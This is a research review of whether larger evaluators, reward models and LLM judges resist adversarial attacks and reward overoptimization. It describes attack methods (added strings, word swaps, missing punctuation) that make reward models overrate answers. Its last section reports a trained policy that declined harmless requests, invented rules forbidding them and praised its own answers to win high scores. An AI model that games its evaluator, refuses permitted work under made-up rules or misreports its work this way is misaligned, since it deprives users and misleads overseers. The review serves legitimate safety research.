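To explain the pattern, the researchers estimated the number of independent directions in which each category's images vary. If λ_j is the variance along direction j, their measure is (Σλ_j)²/Σλ_j². It equals 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and about 1 if a single direction dominates. Real photos of one category score about 10. Images that an ordinary network confidently places in that category score about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. For the most robust networks, the score is around 250, and the recognizable deer came from a category that scored 80.

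A set that spreads in nearly every direction comes close to every point in the space. In a simplified geometric model, the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 when the set has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all of them. This would explain why a slight change is enough to make a network classify any photo as a "cat". As this explanation predicts, more robust networks had lower-dimensional categories. But the study found a correlation across existing networks and did not show that reducing the dimension makes a network robust.

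In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked models that answer questions about pictures, searching for changes to an image of a soccer ball that would make each model call it a cube. A model with no adversarial training did so after the search added what looked like noise, though the ball was still round. The most robust model did so only after the search redrew the ball with flat sides and corners.

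If this carried over to household plans, a robust evaluator would force the planner to write accounts that at least resemble good years. That would be better than rewarding gibberish, and a reviewer could read the accounts and object to them. However, while a picture with flat sides and corners does show something like a cube, an account that reads like a good year can leave out whatever would make the year bad. The photos that fooled both the record network and the people are a small-scale example of this problem.

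### Text classifiers of many sizes

Text is closer than images to what a wellbeing evaluator reads, and the most detailed study of size and robustness in text is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues. They turned ten Pythia models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Pythia is an open family built for research, and its models all learned from the same text. The team also used models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters from the more capable Qwen2.5 family. Each classifier trained on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks.

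| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy before attack, smallest Pythia | Accuracy before attack, largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86% | 96% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 88% | 96% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations an assistant is more helpful | 61% | 61% |
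| Harmless | In which of two conversations an assistant is more harmless | 59% | 69% |

The last two tasks use human preference comparisons, as does the company's evaluator of household years. The models do worst on these tasks, and even the largest Qwen2.5 classifier got only 71% on each. These errors don't inflate the attack success rate, which counts only the examples that a classifier got right before the attack.

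The attacks used an automated search that added a short string of text to each example and kept changing the string to try to reverse the verdict. One version chose the additions at random, and two guided versions used feedback from a model to choose better ones. The added text was mostly nonsense and did not change the right answer. For tasks where this wasn't guaranteed, the researchers confirmed it by hand on a sample.

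Among classifiers not trained against attacks, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the strongest search fooled the smallest Pythia classifier nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, attacks succeeded less often against the 124-million-parameter classifier than against one more than fifty times larger. On word length, size made no visible difference. The larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness.

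Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on requests that they ought to refuse, and each larger model was more robust than the one before. The models had already had safety training, and the researchers suspect that the larger ones learned more from it, which would fit their results from training the classifiers.

Attackers gained more steadily from extra compute. For each model, the odds that an attack succeeds, ρ/(1 − ρ), grew roughly as κ^a, where κ is the compute used for the search. If a is 0.5, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by ten, so three such increases raise a 1% chance of success to about 9%, then 50%, then 91%. Larger models usually had a smaller a, so extra search helped less against them. The researchers found no model size in the range they tested at which more search stopped helping.

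Larger models also take more computation to attack, because every step of the search runs the classifier, and a classifier ten times as large takes about ten times as much computation to run. This wouldn't protect a wellbeing evaluator, because the company pays to run the evaluator during the planner's training. A better measure of the planner's difficulty is how many scores it needs before it finds an exploit. Larger Pythia classifiers took more search steps to fool than smaller ones, while Qwen2.5 classifiers of all sizes took similar numbers of steps.

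### Training on the inputs that fooled them

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers against the attacks. In each round, they ran the search on 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They made the search stronger from round to round because a search of fixed strength soon stopped finding errors.

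Adversarial training worked much better than size alone. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for classifiers of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs held steady or improved. In one spam test, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training compute succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

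Large classifiers reached a given level of robustness after fewer rounds and fewer examples than small ones, but they used more total compute because each example takes more to process. If human judgments are the bottleneck, as they probably are for wellbeing, needing fewer examples matters more than needing less compute. This supports the critic of FAR.AI's agenda who expected larger models to need fewer corrections. However, the spam labels came with the data, and nobody had to decide whether an attacked email was still spam.

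A developer also needs protection against attacks not used in training. Training against the strongest search protected classifiers of all sizes against a weaker one. Training against random additions helped much less against the strongest search. It cut that search's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75% and helped large models even less.

Another test moved the added text, which all the training attacks had put at the end of the input. When the search inserted it nine-tenths of the way through, large classifiers kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the search put the text at the start, no classifier of any size was reliably robust. Size therefore extended the protection only to an attack close to those used in training. A planner could move from overrating the sea to overrating a new job, a bigger change than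 moving ten tokens from the end of an email to the beginning.

The researchers plotted attack compute against defense compute and found a slope below 1 at every model size they studied, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled their compute. The attacker's advantage was larger when the attack differed from the one used in training.

But the whole line moved in the defender's favor as the models grew. Howe and colleagues raise the possibility that, if this trend continues, a large enough classifier would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. Part of the shift occurs because larger models take more compute to run, and the company would be paying for that compute on the planner's behalf.

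### How much more defense a larger classifier needs

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the same experiments to ask how much defense compute a larger model needs to become as robust as a smaller one. The reanalysis covers eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each size, Canale added up the compute used for adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until the attack success rate on spam fell to 10% or less and stayed there at the next test. Canale registered the method before examining the results.

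The compute needed for defense grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A classifier with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about four times as much defense compute (2.6 to 6 times across the interval). All the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so the original training of a model ten times larger took ten times as much compute. As a share of that original training compute, defense fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42, to a little over a third for each tenfold increase in size.

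This is compatible with the finding that the attacker gains whenever both sides double their compute. Canale varied the size of the model and held the attack fixed at 128 search steps, while the slope below 1 comes from holding the size fixed and increasing the attack.

Both can be true. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the number of search steps needed to reach a given success rate is proportional to D^0.5/N^0.3, where D is the defense compute. The 0.5 is an arbitrary slope below 1, and the 0.3 then follows from Canale's exponent.

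| Change in model size | Change in defense compute | Change in search steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | None | 0.5 times |
| 10 times | 4 times | None |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1.6 times |

In the first row, an attacker who doubles the search more than offsets the defender's doubling. The third row is Canale's result. In the last row, the developer keeps defense at a constant share of the training budget, and the larger model withstands 1.6 times as much search. This favors the developer if the search grows slowly. To withstand ten times as many steps, the developer would need a hundred times the defense compute at the original size, and about four hundred times if the model were also ten times larger.

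The N^0.60 result is encouraging about the resources a wellbeing evaluator would need to keep up with an unchanged optimizer. It doesn't show how much the evaluator would need if the optimizer improved, and the company is training its planner so that it will improve.

The exponent is fairly stable on spam. Leaving out one model size at a time gives values between 0.55 and 0.66, and a stricter target of 5% attack success gives 0.58. The exponent was lower on three other tasks, at 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word length, though the last estimate was too uncertain to show whether the compute needed to reach the target grows more slowly than the model. When the defenders had trained only against random additions, no model reached the 10% target against the strongest search, so the compute needed could not be measured.

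A more serious problem is that the training recipe changed with model size. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks grew stronger more gradually over the longer runs. Canale thinks this probably made small models appear to need more compute to defend than they do, and therefore biased the exponent downward. The four smallest sizes shared a recipe, but the exponent estimated from them alone is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be useful. Weak evidence also suggests that the exponent rises with model size.

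None of Canale's four tasks uses the preference comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. All four have clear right answers, so their exponents may not apply to judgments of how well people's lives are going. A second study in the same paper suggests that the exponent can vary a lot with the fault being corrected. Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters to remove unwanted behavior, with no attacker involved. The compute needed to correct false answers barely changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05). For sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes, the estimated exponent was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to rule out compute growing in proportion to model size. An evaluator trained on people's opinions about wellbeing could easily have a fault more like sycophancy than like misjudging spam.

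### Longer reasoning as a defense

Developers can also give a trained model more time to reason before it answers. This needs no examples of attacks and usually improves ordinary performance. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested it on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. In some experiments, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a planted message meant to change its answer. In others, it looked up a fact on a web page that contained misleading instructions. The researchers varied both the attacker's effort and the length of the model's reasoning.

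On most of these tasks, longer reasoning lowered the attack success rate, often to nearly zero. Occasionally a little more reasoning at first made an attack more likely to succeed, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all. Some attacks also targeted the defense itself by pushing a model to cut its reasoning short. Still, these results are some of the best evidence that a more capable evaluator can be more robust without special training. Longer reasoning helped more here than search did for KataGo, where the cyclic attack's success rate never came near zero.

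The benefit was much smaller on images. McDonald and colleagues point out that when o1 classified photos altered to fool a different model, the largest amount of reasoning tested lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. They suspect that reasoning can't help much when the model has misread the input. One of their examples is a photo of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The original model mentioned the snout four times in its reasoning, concluded it was absent and gave the wrong answer. After the researchers adversarially trained only the part that processes images, the model mentioned the snout 28 times.

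The experiments covered several models with different amounts of adversarial training. Those with little or none gained almost nothing from extra computation or from explicit instructions to resist the attack, while the most robust gained a lot. Weakening the attack, so that altered images looked more like the training data, let the less robust models benefit too. The amount of adversarial training explained the results better than model size did. Extra reasoning therefore seems to add to robustness that a model already has, and may not be a substitute for adversarial training.

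Robustness also depends on what the attacker can see. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 become more robust when they reason for longer. But when the attacker could read the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models easier to fool. A company that shows its planner the evaluator's written reasons, so that the planner can learn more from each score, might lose the protection that longer reasoning provides.

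Even with hidden reasoning, the OpenAI results were much weaker when the standard was unclear. One set of tests asked whether a model would help with requests that its safety policy forbids. The attacker often worded a request so that helping was not clearly a violation, and longer reasoning did not reliably stop this. Even human reviewers often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law, and say their work concerns how reliably the judge applies a clear law.

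Some questions about household plans are as clear as arithmetic, such as whether the family can pay its rent in March. An evaluator that reasons for longer should be harder to fool about those. Other questions are open to dispute, as the safety policy was, such as whether a parent's promotion makes up for two years of seeing less of the children. A planner could raise its score by choosing plans whose merit depends on disputable questions, and on the evidence so far, longer reasoning would not reliably prevent this.

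## Reward models of different sizes under optimization

Attacks on text classifiers try to reverse one verdict at a time, whereas developers use a reward model's scores to select another model's answers or to train that model, and many of the high-scoring answers are good. Researchers can therefore measure how answer quality changes as optimization gets stronger, and compare reward models of different sizes under the same pressure.

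### The first overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues used a gold evaluator with 6 billion parameters. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model, called the policy, wrote pairs of answers to written instructions, and the gold evaluator picked the better answer in each pair. The team trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on about 90,000 of these choices. They then optimized the policy's answers against each reward model, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold evaluator.

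One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten candidate answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the gold evaluator scored 0.48. Given a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for a single question fluctuate like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

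Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, and set the original policy's average score to zero. The average gold score is then approximately

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. A larger α means answers improve faster at the start, and a larger β means the improvement fades sooner. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula then correctly predicted the results of a run with 60,000.

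The best-of-n formula has slope α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. It then falls, returning to zero at d = α/β. If β halves and α stays the same, the peak is twice as high and occurs at twice the value of d. Because KL divergence is d², the policy can reach four times the KL divergence before its answers start to get worse.

The difference is even larger when measured in the number of candidates, n, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Here are the gold scores for two made-up reward models, both with α = 0.6.

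| Candidates | d | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | −0.42 | 0.87 |

The weaker reward model does best with about 25 candidates. With 22,000, the answers it chooses are no better than the policy's average answer, while the stronger reward model is just reaching its peak.

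For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βd. The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to β. If α is three times β, cutting β by a tenth almost doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the peak by about a quarter.

### What size, data and a larger policy changed

Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, so the whole benefit of size came from the smaller β. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to reward models misjudging answers unlike those they were trained on, and they interpret its decline as greater robustness. This is some of the clearest evidence that a larger evaluator can withstand more optimization. But β fell roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each equal reduction requires multiplying the model's size by about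 the same factor.

More preference data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same 2,000 four times made no difference. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on ordinary comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size. If that were generally true, the household planner's company could estimate its evaluator's robustness from an ordinary accuracy test.

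The team also tried a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters. It started with better answers, so it had less to gain from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between score and gold score was nearly the same. The larger policy therefore seemed no better at exploiting the evaluator, which would reassure a company that upgrades its planner more often than its evaluator. But the comparison covered only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought neither policy was capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that are.

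A penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the trade-off and had about the same effect as stopping the training early. Either way, the developer has to know where to stop, and the reward model's own score can't be used to find that point because it keeps rising past the peak.

### How much preference data a search needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). In their formula, the best achievable gain in true value grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows the policy. Allowing more divergence therefore raises this gain only until K reaches about log M, after which further gains require more preference comparisons.

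They derive this from a simplified world in which the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given question. A policy with no information about true value produces answers of average value, and a shift of K in KL divergence can improve on that average by at most σ√(2K). The data also limits the improvement. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the question, and carry no information about any other answer. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average.

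Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of candidates can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Suppose the household planner's company has 23,000 comparisons, and one in a hundred of the years they describe is relevant to a particular family. Log(pM) is then about 5.4, which corresponds to about 600 candidates. Making good use of 6,000 candidates would require about 230,000 comparisons and raise the limit on the family's gain by only 19%. This estimate may be optimistic, since the procedure that the paper proves will work needs comparisons to grow with the square of the number of candidates.

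To test the formula, they used a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each M, recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest reward model, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M accounted for 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two fits better. With noise-free labels, √log M was the significantly better fit for both larger models. The formula also fitted well when noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

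In the simplified world, the data limits any evaluator, however large. But the theory leaves out what a real evaluator learned from earlier training on ordinary text, so a larger model may need fewer comparisons than the theory implies. The experiment also used no human judges or reinforcement learning, and it scored only about a million answers, too few to show much about very rare heavy-tailed errors.

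### Attacks on finished reward models

Overoptimization experiments measure how quality changes on average, while adversarial attacks search directly for answers that a finished reward model overrates. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. They took answers that the model correctly scored below a better one and edited them to reverse the order. Each search tried 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps. A separate test inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and counted the attack as successful if the score went up.

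| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and shuffled words | 86% (198 steps) | 57% (347) | 84% (215) |
| Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | 86% (230) | 68% (308) | 88% (166) |
| More natural word swaps | 95% (111) | 90% (180) | 94% (118) |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The model with 3 billion parameters did best against all three kinds of edit. The largest was hardly better than the smallest, and irrelevant sentences raised its scores about four times as often. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the middle one may have done best because of chance differences in training. But if robustness rose steeply with size, an eightfold difference in size should have shown it.

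*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that covers a wider range of model sizes. It contains 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a sound answer and a flawed one that might appeal to a reward model. Some flawed answers cite fake authorities, and others leave out a necessary step or flatter the user. The eight reward models tested, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the sound answer between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time. The largest did so 79.9% of the time, less often than one with 3 billion parameters (82.8%) and one with 8 billion (84.1%).

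These models come from different developers, so differences in training may hide an effect of size. Within one family, InternLM2, the share rose from 70.0% at 1.8 billion parameters to 79.9% at 20 billion, but two of the three kinds of false authority misled the larger model more often. Several models also did badly when the flawed answer omitted the caveats, and one preferred the sound answer in only 21% of those pairs. A household plan could mislead an evaluator in the same way by praising a new job without mentioning that the contract lasts six months.

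The benchmark uses the same pairs for every model, whereas an optimizer adapts to the evaluator it faces. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to attack much larger reward models. The attacker received a high reward when the target scored its answer above the usual level for that question and a different reward model scored it very low. For each target, human judges then compared 50 of the attacker's answers with ordinary ones. The table also shows how often a policy trained only for high scores fooled the target after three times as many training steps as gave the best results.

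| Target's parameters | A weakness the attacker found | Fooled by the overtrained policy | Fooled by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | Answers that repeat the question | 20% | 100% |
| 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 24% | 83% |
| 340 billion | Missing punctuation | 18% | 79% |

The attack succeeded most of the time even against the largest target, which had more than forty times as many parameters as the attacker. It worked less often on larger targets, but the three models differ in much more than size.

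### Why size can help with one and not the other

The two right-hand columns of that table show how a larger reward model can delay overoptimization and still have plenty of exploitable errors. The overtrained policy earned reward for any high-scoring answer, including a good one, and its answers were often still good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. The attacker earned reward specifically for answers that the target overrated. An overoptimization curve depends mostly on the errors a policy reaches as it moves away from its ordinary answers, whereas an attack succeeds if a dedicated search can find any error, including one far from anything the policy would normally write.

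Suppose a small evaluator badly overrates one ordinary plan in a hundred, and a large one only one in ten thousand. Among a hundred ordinary plans, the chance that at least one is badly overrated is 63% for the small evaluator and 1% for the large one. Suppose both also overrate any plan written without punctuation. No ordinary plan is written that way, so these figures don't change, but an attacker can fool both evaluators every time by deleting the punctuation.

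Attack success rates also don't measure how many errors an evaluator has. A search stops at the first error it finds, so an evaluator with ten errors within reach counts as fooled, and so does one with ten thousand. A larger reward model could therefore have far fewer errors without a much lower success rate. Such a model should take more steps to fool, but in the Skywork tests the largest model took about as many steps as the smallest, or fewer.

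A household planner resembles the overtrained policy until honest improvements run out. After that, the attack results become the better guide.

### Retraining the evaluator as the policy changes

Each of these evaluators stayed fixed while something searched for its errors. The argument for continual correction assumes that developers keep retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this would help. Suppose the developer divides reinforcement learning into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and trains a new reward model at the start of every round. If α and β never change, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, and the total is

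d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The extra term is the gain from retraining. It grows by 0.69βd each time the number of rounds doubles, from one to two, then to four, then to eight. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold evaluator of 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold evaluator compared the answers, and the team trained a new reward model and then the policy. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and gold scores rose. For most versions of the method, gains were small after the third round. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every design.

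Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds worked much better than alternatives such as training only on the newest ones. Resetting the policy to its original state at the start of each round was reliable, though it discarded what the policy had learned. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. This supports Gleave's suggestion of rewinding the planner after each correction of its evaluator. It is weaker support for his worry that the planner might learn to hide a bad tendency, because a policy can also get stuck by losing variety in its answers.

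The gold evaluator could label a thousand new pairs almost immediately, and its labels were correct by definition. People take longer to judge household plans, and their judgments can be wrong.

### Combining several evaluators

Developers can also score each answer with an ensemble of several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) proposed combining the scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest one or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. If the lowest score is used, an answer is overrated only when every model overrates it.

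If three evaluators each independently overrate one plan in a thousand, all three overrate the same plan only once in a billion. But evaluators trained on the same comparisons tend to make some of the same mistakes. If they share a tenth of their errors, even the lowest of their scores is too high for about one plan in ten thousand, and adding more evaluators with the same shared errors doesn't help. Shared errors may explain why earlier studies, as summarized by Bukharin and colleagues, found that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

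Disagreement is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues found that its correlation with gold scores was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers from their attacker. Strong disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but penalizing mild disagreement mostly adds noise.

Much larger models can share a reward model's errors too. When a language model with 405 billion parameters judged the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, it counted only 24% as successful, while human judges counted 83%. The same answers may have fooled the larger model.

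### Provers and verifiers

In a prover-verifier game, one model, the prover, writes solutions and another, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tried this on school mathematics problems. They trained some provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and others to write wrong solutions that it would accept. The verifier learned from both and became harder to fool. The method also rewards honest provers for writing solutions that a weaker model can check.

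Bukharin and colleagues point out that the approach only works on tasks where a fixed rule can determine whether an answer is right, so it can't train a general reward model. A company could perhaps use it for the simple arithmetic in a household plan, such as whether the savings cover the deposit on a new flat. For the rest of the plan, the company would have no independent way to identify wrong arguments for the verifier.

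### Training on attacks

Bukharin and colleagues avoided this problem by labeling their attacks automatically. They assumed an answer was bad if one reward model scored it well and another scored it far below normal. They paired about a thousand such answers with ordinary ones, marked the ordinary answers as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. A policy could then train against it for two to three times as many steps before its answers got worse. The best quality the policy reached improved only slightly, and the process used about three times as much computing power as standard training.

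The assumption is reasonable for gibberish, but it could do harm when the evaluator judges wellbeing. Two evaluators might disagree about a year because it is badly described or because it is good in an unusual way, such as one spent sailing with the children. Automatic labels would teach the evaluator to mark down both kinds of year.

Tamber and colleagues combined several kinds of attack in training: typos, gradient-guided word swaps, irrelevant sentences and small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. For a reward model with 3 billion parameters, this cut the success rate of typo attacks from 93% to 63%, of gradient-guided swaps from 95% to 65%, and of irrelevant sentences from 2.3% to 0.03%. More natural word swaps still worked 97% of the time, down from 99%, but needed about 70% more steps. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed.

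Tamber and colleagues used the same method on a reward model with 8 billion parameters, then trained one policy against it and another against the standard version. The policy trained against the more robust model stayed closer to its starting point. A language model judge preferred its answers in 46% of comparisons and the other policy's in 43%, with the rest tied. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46% and 40%. Here too, making an evaluator much harder to attack brought a much smaller gain under ordinary optimization.

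Liu and colleagues repaired reward models without retraining them. Each model's score is a weighted sum of internal features. For each of the three or four patterns that caused a model the most errors, they used about twenty example pairs to find the combination of features that raised the scores of flawed answers, then removed its influence on the score. On those patterns, the eight models preferred the sound answer more often, by 21 points on average. Three of the models got slightly worse on the remaining patterns. Correcting so many mistakes with so few examples suggests that at least some errors come in groups with a common cause. Errors could run out only if this were true. The team did not train a policy against the repaired models, so it is unclear whether an optimizer would have found new errors.

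### When an attack stops working

Bukharin and colleagues came closest to removing all of a reward model's errors. After two rounds of retraining, their attacker could no longer fool the model. But the attack finds only answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses every error they share. Its examples were also too similar, which probably explains why adding more than about a thousand of them made the trained policy worse. Tamber and colleagues note that nobody ran the standard attacks on the retrained models. In Go, too, each defender learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, but the adversary found another way to win after further training.

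An attack may also fail because it was too short. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a model that ranks search results. After training on typos, the model seemed well protected, because searches of up to about 8,000 variants succeeded only 9% of the time. When they raised that limit sixteenfold, the success rate rose to 78%.

None of these experiments reached a point where new errors stopped appearing. Some kinds became rare, most clearly those caused by irrelevant sentences, which are also among the easiest to recognize and label. In the same tests, errors persisted under the attack that swapped in natural-sounding words. Of the four attacks, this one is closest to what a household planner would do, since a planner can describe a poor year in fluent prose and doesn't need typos or gibberish.

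## Experiments that vary the strength of evaluator and optimizer

The reward models in those experiments gave a score without explaining it. An LLM judge can write out its reasoning first, and longer reasoning made OpenAI's models harder to fool on questions with clear answers. If longer reasoning also protected judges used in training, a company could strengthen its evaluator by letting it reason for longer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small language models against judges of several sizes, with and without reasoning.

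### Judges that reason before they score

The gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. It scored answers to everyday instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scores to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning as well as its scores, and were then trained further with a reward for coming close to the gold score. These reasoning judges take more compute to train and run, so the largest of them had 8 billion parameters.

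The team then used the judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold evaluator score the results. Running a judge that reasoned took as many processors as training the policy.

Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended in severe overoptimization. Most reached the judge's top score of 9 while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and usually allowed gold scores to peak higher first, much as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

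Gold scores kept rising for policies trained against the larger reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, gold scores still declined, but less sharply.

The table compares this with each judge's ordinary accuracy, measured as agreement with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of answers. Perfect agreement scores 100 and chance-level agreement scores 0.

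| Judge | Agreement with the gold evaluator | Gold scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Overoptimization |
| The same, with grading criteria from the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Overoptimization |
| 8 billion, reasoning, never shown the gold evaluator's reasoning | 86.0 | Overoptimization |
| 4 billion, reasoning, imitating the gold evaluator | 85.9 | Kept rising |
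| 8 billion, reasoning, imitating the gold evaluator | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The most accurate judge in the table failed, and the least accurate one appeared to succeed. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on ordinary comparisons are equally robust, but that pattern doesn't seem to hold across different kinds of judge. The household planner's company therefore couldn't safely choose between judges by comparing their accuracy on ordinary plans.

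### Why the gold scores kept rising

When the researchers read the answers behind the rising scores, they found that the policy had learned to mislead the gold evaluator too. In all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, a policy with 8 billion parameters, trained against a judge with 4 billion, declined a harmless request, invented a rule that seemed to forbid it, and added a favorable assessment of its own answer. The gold evaluator accepted the invented rule and gave these unhelpful answers high scores.

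The researchers had seen some manipulative answers in early trials, so they had already warned the gold evaluator against them in its instructions. They rewrote the instructions several times to describe this particular trick, but it still worked.

The policy's strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in its training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a reference model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on a set of harder, more technical requests. Another policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder set. Its answers added requirements the user had never mentioned and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark the competing answer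 down for ignoring them.

A fairly weak policy can mislead judges far more capable than itself. Both stronger judges date from 2025, and the best judges of late 2026 might not accept these answers. But the policy never trained against GPT-4.1, whereas a planner normally trains against its evaluator and so has a better chance of finding something that misleads it.

Reasoning seemed to protect a judge only if the judge had learned to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning, probably because imitation copied the gold evaluator's blind spots along with its good judgment. A policy that exploited such a judge was then also exploiting the gold evaluator, so no gap appeared between their scores. The other judges made different errors, which the gold evaluator could detect, so the judges that shared its errors looked best.

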